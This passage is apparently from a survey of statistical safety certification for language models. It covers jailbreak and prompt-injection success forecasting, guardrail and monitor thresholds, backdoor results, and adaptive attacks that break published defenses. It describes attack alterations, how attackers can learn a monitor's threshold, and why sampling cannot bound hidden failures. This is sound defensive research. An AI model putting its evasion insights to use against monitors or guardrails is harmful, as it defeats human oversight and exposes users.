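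An attacker's success over many tries also depends on whether the goal can change. The fitted values for this attack imply an average success rate of about 15% per try, so an attacker who picked a new goal each time would almost certainly get at least one harmful answer within 30 tries. When the goals were fixed, 1,000 tries at each succeeded for only 92.6% of them.

To check the predictions, Feng, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 tries at each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, for every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They picked 100 tries per request at random, as if these were all a tester had, and predicted the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 tries would succeed. Across the 12 combinations, SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

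That is impressive accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, but the prediction erred in the unsafe direction, too low, in nine of the 12 combinations. In the worst case it was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. The target models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, are small and no longer new. The team left out frontier models because of their cost, so the test gives little evidence about systems where attacks rarely succeed.

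Such systems are harder for the method because a Beta distribution gives no goal a success rate of exactly zero, which implies that an attack will eventually reach every goal. Some goals may in fact be unreachable, in which case the curve levels off below 100%. Feng, Liu and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, but 100 tries without a success can hardly distinguish a rate of zero from one of 0.01%. At 100,000 tries, a rate of 0.01% would almost certainly produce at least one success.

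The judge's errors accumulate too. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable responses, and its errors are independent, then within 1,000 tries the model will appear to fail on 63% of the goals it always handles safely. A false-positive rate that hardly matters in an ordinary benchmark can therefore account for most of the failures measured in a test with many repeats.

### Predicting the worst query

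Because a model samples its words at random, a single query also has a failure rate of its own. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this rate the query's elicitation probability. Measuring it provides more information than a pass or a fail, since it distinguishes a jailbreak that nearly worked from one that had no chance. Their method uses the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict the most dangerous one in a much larger deployment:

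1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 test queries from $D$ and measure the elicitation probability $r$ of each. The tester can sample many responses, or read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful response.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log r)$, which rises with $r$ and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and plot the logarithm of that share against the score.
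4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected after release.
5. Convert the score at that point back into a probability with $r = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$. This is the forecast for the worst of the $n$ queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at high scores. They support this choice by its fit to their data and by analogy with how language models improve during training, but they do not prove it.

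Suppose that in the test, the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%. On the fitted line, each tenfold step multiplies $-\log r$ by the same factor, 0.75 in this case. The next two steps give 0.56% for the top 0.01% of queries and 2.1% for the top 0.001%. The worst query among 100,000 would get a harmful response about once in 50 attempts, even though the developer had seen no elicitation probability above a fraction of a percent.

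The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers measured how likely Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. They used small subsets of the queries to forecast the results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for the total risk. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and the table compares it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

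| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen danger level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployed ones. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it overestimates more often than it underestimates. But its errors can be very large. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

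Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecast correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

All of this assumes that the test queries and the deployed queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and restrict their misuse experiments to attackers who do not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. Their method therefore extrapolates only to more queries of the same kind. They expect it to work for billions of queries, but tested it only up to a thousand times the sample size.

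### Forecasts and certificates

SABER and the extreme-value method produce forecasts, not certificates. A certificate for $D$ is valid whatever the pattern of failures, but these forecasts assume that the pattern in the sample continues outside it. SABER can give a confidence interval for its forecast, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the curve, so more tests narrow it even if the curve has the wrong shape.

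Suppose that one query in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that always defeats the model, and that all other queries behave regularly. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such phrase. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from regular queries, and the fitted line may predict a low risk for 100,000 queries even though about ten of them will contain the phrase.

If the same 1,000 queries produced no failures, a certificate would put $p$ below 0.3% at 95% one-sided confidence. The odd phrase's rate of 0.01% is within that limit, so the bound is correct. But an attacker who tries 100,000 times at a rate of 0.3% is practically certain to succeed, so the certificate gives no useful assurance at that scale. A forecast would be more informative, but it may be wrong by an unknown amount.

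A forecast can still be useful for decisions where some errors are acceptable, such as where to spend a testing budget. Jones and colleagues used theirs to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write attack queries. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

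### Repeated attacks on certified guardrails

Jawad and colleagues tested guardrails against repeated attempts, including one whose system prompt CRISP had certified at a 10% missed-attack rate. They took 30 attacks from the BIPIA test data and prepared altered versions of each. Some had scrambled letters or look-alike characters, and others hid the attack in the middle of a document or presented it as a quotation. An attack with a budget of $N$ succeeded if the guardrail allowed any of its first $N$ versions.

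The CRISP prompt's missed-attack rate stayed at or below 7% through $N = 100$. MIPROv2 and GEPA are ordinary optimizers that maximize average accuracy. The rate reached 80% by $N = 40$ for MIPROv2's prompt and by $N = 100$ for GEPA's.

The certificate does not explain this result. The calibration distribution consisted of BIPIA attacks in their original form, so the altered versions are not draws from it. Many of the alterations probably have zero probability under that distribution, so neither $Np$ nor any other density-ratio bound applies to them. Even for 100 draws from that distribution, a certified rate of 10% would give $Np = 10$, which is vacuous as a bound on a probability.

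The CRISP prompt's strictness is a more likely explanation. On the ordinary test data, it missed 2% of attacks and blocked 42% of harmless inputs. The MIPROv2 prompt missed 37% of attacks and blocked 12% of harmless inputs, and the GEPA prompt missed 33% and blocked 10%. A prompt that blocks so much is harder to get past, whether or not it is certified. The test also counted an attack as successful once the guardrail allowed it, without checking that the altered text would still work on the system behind the guardrail.

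The result shows how much goals can differ. If every try had an independent 2% chance, at least one of 100 tries would succeed 87% of the time. The observed rate was at most 7%, so the guardrail must have blocked nearly every version of most attacks.

A tester can certify a guardrail against this kind of repeated attack by treating each series of tries as one draw. Here, a draw is an original attack together with its 100 versions, and it counts as a failure if the guardrail allows any of them. A 7% failure rate over 30 attacks means two failures, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.8% to 22.1%. That interval applies to this way of altering attacks and this number of tries, provided that the 30 series are independent draws. To certify a success rate below 5% for series of 1,000 tries, the tester would need 59 series without a success, or 59,000 queries. Certifying the same limit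 through single queries would take almost as many, but the series result remains valid even if the tries within a series depend on one another.

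## Why sampling alone cannot bound the risk from every attacker

Certifying whole series of tries covers attackers whose method the tester can sample. A buyer may also want an upper limit on the success rate of any attacker, whatever the method. No procedure that uses only samples from $D$ can provide such a limit below 100%. The proof compares two systems that the tester cannot tell apart.

### Two systems with the same test results

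The proof has three premises:

- The tester knows the system only through its responses to queries drawn from $D$.
- Two systems can behave identically on every query outside some set $S$, which has a tiny probability $\eta$ under $D$.
- An attacker may send only queries from $S$.

Suppose system A never fails, and system B responds exactly as A does outside $S$ but fails on every query in $S$. If $n$ independent draws all miss $S$, the tester sees the same responses from both systems. The chance of this is $(1-\eta)^n$, which is at least $1-n\eta$. If $\eta$ is one in a billion and $n$ is one million, the chance is 99.9%.

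Sets this small are common. C3LLM's random-node rule without jailbreaks gives each conversation a probability of about one in nine billion, so $S$ could consist of nine conversations. If $S$ lies outside the support of $D$, then $\eta$ is zero and no test drawn from $D$ will include any of it.

Now suppose that a procedure computes an upper limit $U$ on any attacker's success rate, with 95% confidence. Against system B, an attacker who sends only queries from $S$ always succeeds, so $U$ must be 100% in at least 95% of tests on B. Since A and B produce the same results in 99.9% of tests, $U$ must also be 100% in at least 94.9% of tests on A, which never fails. In general, at confidence $1-\alpha$,

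$$\Pr(U < 100\% \mid \text{system A}) \le \alpha + n\eta.$$

If a bound must hold against every attacker with 95% confidence, a tester who samples queries could do about as well by ignoring the system and reporting a limit of 100% nineteen times out of twenty. Drawing more queries does not help, because for any sample size $n$, the queries that cause failures may be too rare for the sample to be likely to include one, or may lie outside the support of the sampling distribution.

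The ordinary certificate is still correct for both systems. A million runs without a failure bound the failure rate under $D$ below about three in a million, and the true rate is zero for A and one in a billion for B.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a similar result for estimates of the risk. If the attacker sends only queries from $S$, any estimate has an average error of at least $(1-\eta)^n/4$ for one of the two systems. In the example, that is about 25 percentage points.

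*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that safety is a statement about every input. One failing run therefore refutes it, but no finite list of passed tests covers every input unless the system has so few possible paths that someone can list and check them all. In that case, the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the deployed system.

A malicious trainer could also create such a set on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the trainer can hide one in a classifier so that no efficient test will detect it.

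None of this shows that a particular system has a hidden set of failures. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) add a similar caveat to a different impossibility result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They prove that for some policies every guardrail misjudges infinitely many possible outputs, but note that this sets no minimum on the average error rate, so a guardrail can still be accurate in ordinary use.

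### The parallel with domain adaptation

Machine-learning researchers met the same obstacle in domain adaptation, where a system learns from one source of data and must then work on another. For example, a spam filter may be trained on some people's email and used on someone else's. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labeled examples from the source and unlabeled examples from the target.

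One of their constructions uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. The even points could all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1, and the learner's data would be the same in both cases. Whatever classifier the learner picks, its error rates on the target in the two cases add up to 100%, so the error is at least 50% in one of them.

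The learner fails even though the source and target share the same labeling rule (the covariate shift assumption). The two distributions are also similar in that any interval contains nearly the same share of each, although their total variation distance is 1. The missing assumption is that a single rule from the learner's limited set of candidates works well on both. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that this assumption and the similarity of the two distributions are together enough for learning, and that covariate shift cannot replace either.

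For a certificate, covariate shift means that the live system is the one the tester examined. This is necessary for a bound to hold on new queries, but it is not sufficient. The tester also has less information than the learner, who sees unlabeled examples from the target distribution.

A later result is less relevant to certificates because it is about learning a good classifier rather than testing a fixed system. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed to learn can grow without limit as the domain grows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls their setting extremely favorable, since each point is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. Under that condition, a fixed system's failure rate on the target is at most twice its rate on the source.

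### Failures that leave traces

System B is artificial. Real models' failures come from training, which tends to produce similar behavior on similar queries. A model that fails badly on one phrasing may fail occasionally on many others, and a random sample could include some of these failures. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues rely on such a pattern.

Suppose that a system's failing queries, if it has any in the support of $D$, have a combined probability of at least 0.1%. Then 2,995 runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that there are none, and so no attacker who stayed within the support could succeed. Without this assumption, the same runs would only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The runs cannot test the assumption, because a system whose failing queries had a much lower combined probability would probably have given the same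 results.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some theoretical support. It considers attackers who can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, only through the labels of training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn during training the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by running the same training.

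Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the trigger depended on a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

This result rules out one way to plant a rule that defenders cannot learn, but it does not bound the risk. The defender needs full access to the model and representative examples of the trigger, and random draws from $D$ will seldom include such examples if the trigger is rare. The result also does not cover attackers who write the model's weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in some of the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues.

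A weaker assumption is that systems like B are possible but unlikely. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) applies this approach to the learning problem by putting a probability distribution over the possible truths and measuring a learner's average error, so that hard but rare cases count for little. But the learner must know that distribution, and the guarantee covers only the average.

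Nearly all of a certificate's assurance would come from the assumed distribution. If a tester starts with a 99% belief that the system is A and a 1% belief that it is B, a million clean runs lower the belief in B only to 0.999%.

### Attackers who have to search

An attacker can concentrate on $S$ only after finding it. Srivastava considers a hidden set placed at random, so every query has the same chance $\eta$ of being in it. An attacker who makes $m$ queries then finds the set with probability at most $m\eta$, even if they base each query on earlier responses. With a million queries and an $\eta$ of one in a billion, the chance is at most 0.1%.

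An attacker who knows no more than the tester therefore faces the same odds, and limiting the number of queries bounds the chance of success. As with repeated draws from $D$, the limit has to cover all attackers' queries together.

Srivastava notes that to do better, an attacker needs information the tester lacks. This information is a secret key in the formal proof, but in practice it could be access to the model's weights or knowledge of a technique that worked on a similar model. Kaur lists published attacks that put a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play, and people who know these patterns don't have to search at random.

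This makes it hard to rely on both replies at once. A sample may reveal failures that follow a pattern, but attackers can use the pattern too. Failures scattered at random are hard for both attackers and testers to find. A defender is best off when testers know a pattern that attackers don't, but a sample from $D$ cannot show that this is the case.

An operator can limit an attacker's queries but not the attacker's knowledge or skill. Evidence about knowledge and skill has to come from elsewhere, such as the measured success of adaptive attacks. Another option is to restrict the claim to a defined set of attacks, which allows a different kind of certificate.

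### Evidence from inside the system

Testers who can inspect the model can use its internal state as well as its responses. Srivastava analyzes a probe that reads this state and flags when the hidden behavior is active. If the probe catches 90% of such cases and correctly clears 90% of the others, testers need about 62,000 samples under Srivastava's formula to estimate the deployed risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

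The tester must know the probe's accuracy, and the formula requires independent samples of both test and deployed queries. A probe can reveal a failure that responses alone would not show, but the tester still needs to know what attackers will send.

Controlling the system's actions avoids some of this difficulty. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. An operator could use such a monitor to stop an AI agent from deleting files, whatever prompt led it to try. The guarantee covers only harms that someone can define as actions, so it is less useful for a chatbot whose harmful output is text.

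### Abstaining on unfamiliar queries

Allowing a system to decline some inputs can make possible a guarantee that it could not have if it had to answer every input. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any distribution-free guarantee under arbitrary shift needs either this option or structural assumptions.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first such guarantee for a broad range of classifiers. They start from the problem that an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it forever. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

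1. Train a classifier on labeled examples.
2. Collect a batch of new, unlabeled inputs, which an attacker may have chosen with full knowledge of the classifier.
3. Search a fixed class of alternative classifiers for one that agrees with the first on the training inputs but often disagrees with it on the new ones.
4. Refuse every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such alternative remains.

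Classifiers A and B are both in the allowed class, agree on the training data, and differ only on $S$. An attacker could defeat the sampled certificate by concentrating on $S$, but filling the batch with inputs from $S$ now makes A and B disagree often. The algorithm therefore refuses those inputs, without needing to know which classifier is right.

With enough data, the system is guaranteed to rarely answer a new input wrongly and rarely refuse inputs like those in training. In one experiment with handwritten letters, the attackers repeated misclassified letters many times. In another, the training data had only lowercase letters, but the test data also included capitals. A simple version of the method kept its accuracy high and refused mostly the repeated errors and the capitals.

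This protection requires the system to see a batch of new inputs before it decides what to refuse, but a chatbot replies at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service could run the check daily and review what it flags, but by then it would already have sent the first harmful responses. The correct labels must also follow the same rule as before. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that learning against adversarially chosen inputs requires some relationship between the training and test labels.

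The correct rule must also belong to a known class of limited complexity. If the class included every possible rule, then for each unfamiliar input some alternative would disagree with the correct rule, and the system would have to refuse all unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has shown that the rule that separates safe from harmful responses belongs to a suitable class.

The refusal rate also has no fixed limit when the queries change, because it can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new query distributions. If the system refuses 1% of ordinary queries and the distance is 0.05, it may refuse up to 6% of the new ones. If the new queries have nothing in common with the old ones, it may refuse them all. That is good if the new queries come from attackers, but not if they come from customers in a new country.

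Errors and refusals also trade off when no rule in the class fits both the old and the new labels perfectly. Let the misfit $\lambda$ measure how poorly the best single rule fits them. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that refuses a share $r$ of ordinary inputs and wrongly answers a share $\lambda/r$ of new ones, up to constant factors. If $\lambda$ is 1%, setting $r$ to 10% makes both shares around 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in a similar setting no method can bring both shares far below the square root of the misfit.

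A guarantee against the worst case can require even more refusals. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) studies attackers who collect individually harmless pieces of information that are dangerous together. Suppose there are 100 pieces, and one unknown combination of three is harmful. There are 161,700 possible combinations. A conversation with ten pieces contains 120 of them, so 500 harmless conversations rule out at most 60,000. To be certain of catching the harmful combination, the system would have to flag all the remaining ones, which number more than 100,000.

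### Three purposes for a certificate

The two-systems argument matters more for some uses of a certificate than for others. It does not affect a tester who wants to prove that a risk exists, because an observed failure is real whatever else the system does. Testers can also still compare systems' failure rates under the same $D$, but such comparisons do not show which system would better resist an attacker who chooses other queries.

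*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. Comparing models can require a larger sample than certifying one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model, compared with the 299 clean runs that rule out a 1% rate for one model.

The argument matters little for estimating risk in ordinary use, as long as $D$ matches the traffic. If nobody is looking for $S$, a set with a probability of one in a billion adds at most one failure per billion queries. When exact enforcement is impossible, Amer and colleagues recommend this kind of claim, which gives a tolerated error rate for a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary.

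We still need evidence that $D$ matches the traffic. Kaur compared two public attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so a failure rate on these benchmarks is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday use. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

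The third purpose is to assure security against people trying to cause a failure. The argument applies in full here because the attacker does not have to draw from $D$. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which evaluators search for weaknesses, does not imply that the risks are low, especially when the evaluators have limited access or resources.

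People who use tests for security assurance can reply that a failed attack by a skilled team is still evidence, and Kaur shows how to weigh it. Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of systems with a serious weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds of a serious weakness by nine, and a second independent failure divides them by nine again. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. To estimate the 90%, testers must run the campaign against systems known to have a serious weakness. The result then depends on whether such a campaign would find any serious weakness in the new system.

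## What happens when attackers are new or adapt

A calibration sample can lack an attack strategy because the tester didn't know of it, or because an attacker designed it later to beat the finished system. In the first case, some thresholds kept working on the missing strategies and others failed. Results in the second case are much worse. When researchers tuned attacks to 12 published defenses, they substantially broke all of them.

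### Conf-Guard's stopping rule and guarantee

Conf-Guard, the jailbreak monitor, comes with both a formal guarantee and a test on unfamiliar strategies. It halts a conversation $z$ once the score $s(z_{:t})$, computed after turn $t$, falls to the threshold $\lambda$. The last turn that the user sees is

$$\tau(z,\lambda) = \left(\text{first } t \text{ with } s(z_{:t}) \le \lambda\right) - 1,$$

or the final turn if the score never falls that low. The rule subtracts 1 because the monitor reads each response before the user does and withholds the one that triggers it. Let $\tau_*$ be the last turn before the first unsafe response. If the model would give an unsafe answer in turn 4, then $\tau_*$ is 3, and the monitor succeeds if it triggers in turn 4 or earlier.

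For a target success rate $\gamma$, the operator picks the lowest threshold $\hat\lambda$ that stops at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of the $n$ calibration attacks in time. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a new attack $Z$,

$$\Pr\left[\tau(Z,\hat\lambda) \le \tau_*\right] \ge \gamma,$$

provided that the new conversation and the calibration conversations are exchangeable, and that the designers chose the score without using any of them.

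The researchers combined two scores to interrupt fewer harmless conversations. One is a classifier's estimate of whether a jailbreak has occurred. The other is how unusual the latest response is, measured by its distance from the five most similar responses in a harmless collection. This second score needs no examples of attacks, so it may catch a new strategy if that strategy produces unusual responses. When calibration and test attacks came from the same source, the researchers found no violation of the guarantee in any of the 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting.

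### Drawing attackers from a pool

Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a reasonable assumption even for attackers who adapt during a conversation. They imagine that the developer picks an attacker at random from a finite pool for each malicious conversation. The attacker then tries as hard as she can to jailbreak the model, and the resulting conversations are exchangeable. They consider this realistic because a developer could hire randomly chosen red teams.

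The argument is correct for the process it describes, even if the monitor is switched off during calibration. Halting only cuts a conversation short, and an attacker who has never encountered the monitor behaves the same way up to that point. But later attacks must come from the same pool as the calibration attacks, in the same proportions, and neither condition is likely to hold after release.

The share of attacks that comes from each attacker can change without any new attackers or tactics. Suppose the pool has 100 attackers, and the monitor always stops 90 of them and never stops the other ten. If attackers are picked at random, it stops 90% of attacks. After release, people who fail tend to give up and people who succeed tend to come back. If each of the ten successful attackers starts 20 conversations and each of the others starts one, the ten account for 200 of the 290 attacks, and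 the monitor stops only 31%.

The pool of hired attackers can also fail to represent real ones. A developer can hire only people willing to work for it, which excludes most criminals and anyone who hasn't started jailbreaking yet. If 30% of real attacks come from people outside the pool, a guarantee that the monitor stops 90% of the pool's attacks ensures only that it stops 63% of attacks overall, because it might stop none of the outsiders' attacks.

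Miss rates can differ greatly between attackers. At a threshold that interrupted 5% of harmless conversations, Conf-Guard missed 12.5% of attacks by an AI attacker built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 47.2% of attacks written by human red-teamers. The two tests also used different target models and harmless conversations, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an operator who calibrates on AI attackers because they are cheap has little reason to expect the same miss rate against people.

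The developer also needs to pick the attacker at random again for each conversation. If it instead hires ten teams and collects 40 conversations from each, the conversations are clustered by team, just as prompts from a common template are clustered, so a conversation from an eleventh team is not exchangeable with them.

Attackers who learn the threshold cause a more basic failure. The hired attackers can't react to the threshold because it is set after their conversations, but later attackers can. They learn from each halt that they went too far, and after several conversations they may know roughly how far they can go. The conformal argument treats a new attack as equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of calibration attacks, but someone who knows the threshold can aim for a spot just beyond it. The theorem then no longer applies, because the new conversation depends on the calibration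 data through $\hat\lambda$.

A developer can partly fix this by setting the threshold first, then picking new attackers at random from the pool and giving each of them, say, a week with the complete system. Each attacker's week is one trial, which fails if the attacker gets through at least once. If 50 attackers work independently and none succeeds, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is 7.1%. This limit allows for anything an attacker can learn about the threshold in a week. The test takes 50 person-weeks of skilled work, and the bound covers only this pool, threshold and amount of time.

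### Three strategies left out of calibration

In the main experiments, the AI attacker used 13 multi-turn strategies from published research. Zhang and colleagues also calibrated Conf-Guard on ten of these strategies and tested it only on the other three. They repeated this with every classifier, against a target model instructed to be unusually compliant. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for example when the score relied on LlamaPromptGuard-2, a small classifier that reads only the user's prompts. The researchers conclude that Conf-Guard can be quite robust to such shifts, but that exchangeability matters.

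This was a fairly mild shift, because the same AI attacker used the old and new strategies against the same target, and little changed except its instructions. All three held-out strategies were already public, and nobody had designed them to beat Conf-Guard. The result is therefore some evidence of how Conf-Guard would perform against the next published strategy, but hardly any of how it would perform against someone who sets out to defeat it.

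In principle, a tester could seek a guarantee for new strategies by treating each strategy, rather than each conversation, as one item. The tester would find the threshold that stops 90% of attacks for each of the ten strategies and then use the strictest of these thresholds. If an eleventh strategy were exchangeable with the ten, the chance that it needed a stricter threshold would be at most one in 11, or about 9%. But people look for strategies that current defenses miss rather than choosing them at random, so a new strategy is likely to be harder to stop than a typical old one.

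### Detecting that the attacks have changed

An operator who can't keep the pool from changing might still hope to notice when it does. Qian, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) with 11 attack methods and four small open models, treating one method at a time as unknown. Their detectors compare the model's internal representation of each attack prompt with examples from every known method. For each known method, they compute a p-value, roughly the share of that method's examples that are at least as unusual as the new prompt.

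A low p-value for one known method doesn't show that a prompt comes from a new one, because it may come from another known method. A detector called Persist-3 therefore averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and checks whether any single known method could explain them. It raises an alarm if no known method can explain the prompts on three checks in a row. Another detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole history.

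In the main test, attackers switched from a known method to an unknown one after 500 prompts and sent 500 more. Persist-3 detected the switch in 46% of cases and SR-DKW in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams, each from a single known method. Detection was strongly correlated (0.98) with how far the new method was from the nearest known one.

An alarm is therefore good evidence that something has changed, but a lack of alarms is only weak evidence of no change. A bound may still hold for some of the missed methods, because a monitor might score their prompts much like the old ones, but similar internal representations do not guarantee similar scores. The detectors also had an easier task than an operator would, because each stream contained only attack prompts from one method at a time, while real traffic mixes many attackers with far more ordinary users.

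### Separate thresholds for different fields

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower problem, in which thresholds transferred better. AI agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "send email" with fields for the recipient, the body and any attachments. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads to try to change those fields. Text from these untrusted sources may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient.

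The method sorts fields by role. A "target" field says where an action goes, such as a recipient or a bank account, and other roles include credentials, commands and ordinary content. Each field gets a score that rises if it resembles the untrusted text more than the user's own request. The field passes if its score is at or below the threshold for its role. To set that threshold, the operator takes $n_r$ labeled fields with role $r$ and picks the highest value for which

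$$\frac{\text{violations that would pass} + 1}{n_r + 1} \le \alpha_r,$$

where $\alpha_r$ is the role's risk budget and a violation is a field that untrusted text has changed against the user's wishes. A 2% budget requires at least 49 labeled fields. Credentials were too rare for this, so the researchers pooled them with other high-risk roles.

When a single budget covers all fields, a rare role can have a high violation rate even if the overall rate is low. If target fields make up 12% of all fields, an overall violation rate of 1% is compatible with a rate of about 8% among targets. In one experiment with a 10% overall budget, the overall rate was 2.9%, yet every attacked target field got through.

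To test unfamiliar conditions, Rahman and colleagues used a benchmark with four suites of tools, for banking, office work, Slack and travel. They calibrated on three suites and tested on the fourth, whose tools and field names were all different. Holding out each suite in turn, with six models, gave 24 conditions. The table shows how the methods did with a 2% budget for target fields and no recalibration. The single fixed threshold is a simplified stand-in for PACT, a published defense.

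| Method | Conditions within budget | Worst violation rate | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One conformal threshold | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Fixed threshold for each role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

The method that always met its budget was also the strictest, but strictness alone doesn't explain its success. The single conformal threshold interfered with almost as many harmless fields and met the budget in only half of the conditions. Setting a separate limit for each role made the difference, probably for two reasons. First, an overall rate depends on the mix of fields, so it rises if a new suite has more bank accounts and fewer email bodies, but a limit for each role is unaffected by the mix. Second, roles keep their meaning from one suite to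 the next. A bank account and an email recipient have different names and formats, but both should come from the user.

In eight other tests with new attacks or new models, fixed thresholds for each role and conformal thresholds both met the budget every time, while single thresholds met it in about 60% of cases. The conformal calculation therefore added nothing in these tests, although it may have helped with the unseen suites. Rahman and colleagues say the original certificate does not extend to an unseen suite, so 24 out of 24 is an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

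They also simulated an attacker who takes several successful attacks of kinds missing from the calibration data and uses the one hardest to detect. Violations got past the single threshold in 3.6% to 6.5% of target fields, but none got past the thresholds for each role. This attacker is adaptive in a limited sense, because it chooses among existing attacks and does not write new ones against the defense.

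In another test, which came closer to an attack on the defense itself, the researchers removed the detector's main clue, text that the agent has copied word for word. The detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.39 on a standard measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5. With the single threshold, 4.8% of all target fields on average were then violated and still allowed, and 60% in the worst case. The method with separate roles stayed within its budget only after recalibration on labeled examples of the new attacks, and it blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

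Even under ordinary conditions, agents completed fewer tasks with the protection. In replays of recorded tasks, they completed 35.1% without a defense. With thresholds for each role, they completed 9.9% if the system rejected suspicious calls and 25.2% if it restored the suspicious fields to trusted values.

### Attacks tuned to a defense

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defense, they chose the kind of attack that seemed most promising and tuned it to that defense. They used automated optimization and a competition with more than 500 human participants. As is usual in computer security, they assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power.

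The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Two of the defenses had let through as few as 1% of attacks in a fixed benchmark, but over 95% of the tuned attacks succeeded against them. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Keeping a design secret helped only a little. Against one defense, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it worked and 95% with full knowledge.

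A static test set consists of attacks that worked on some earlier system, and developers may have built their defense with the same examples in mind. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were "often among the easiest to break" with new attacks. A larger sample from the same benchmark would only have made the 1% figure more precise. By the total variation bound, the distance between the benchmark attacks and the tuned attacks is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, so no method for small shifts could have covered the change.

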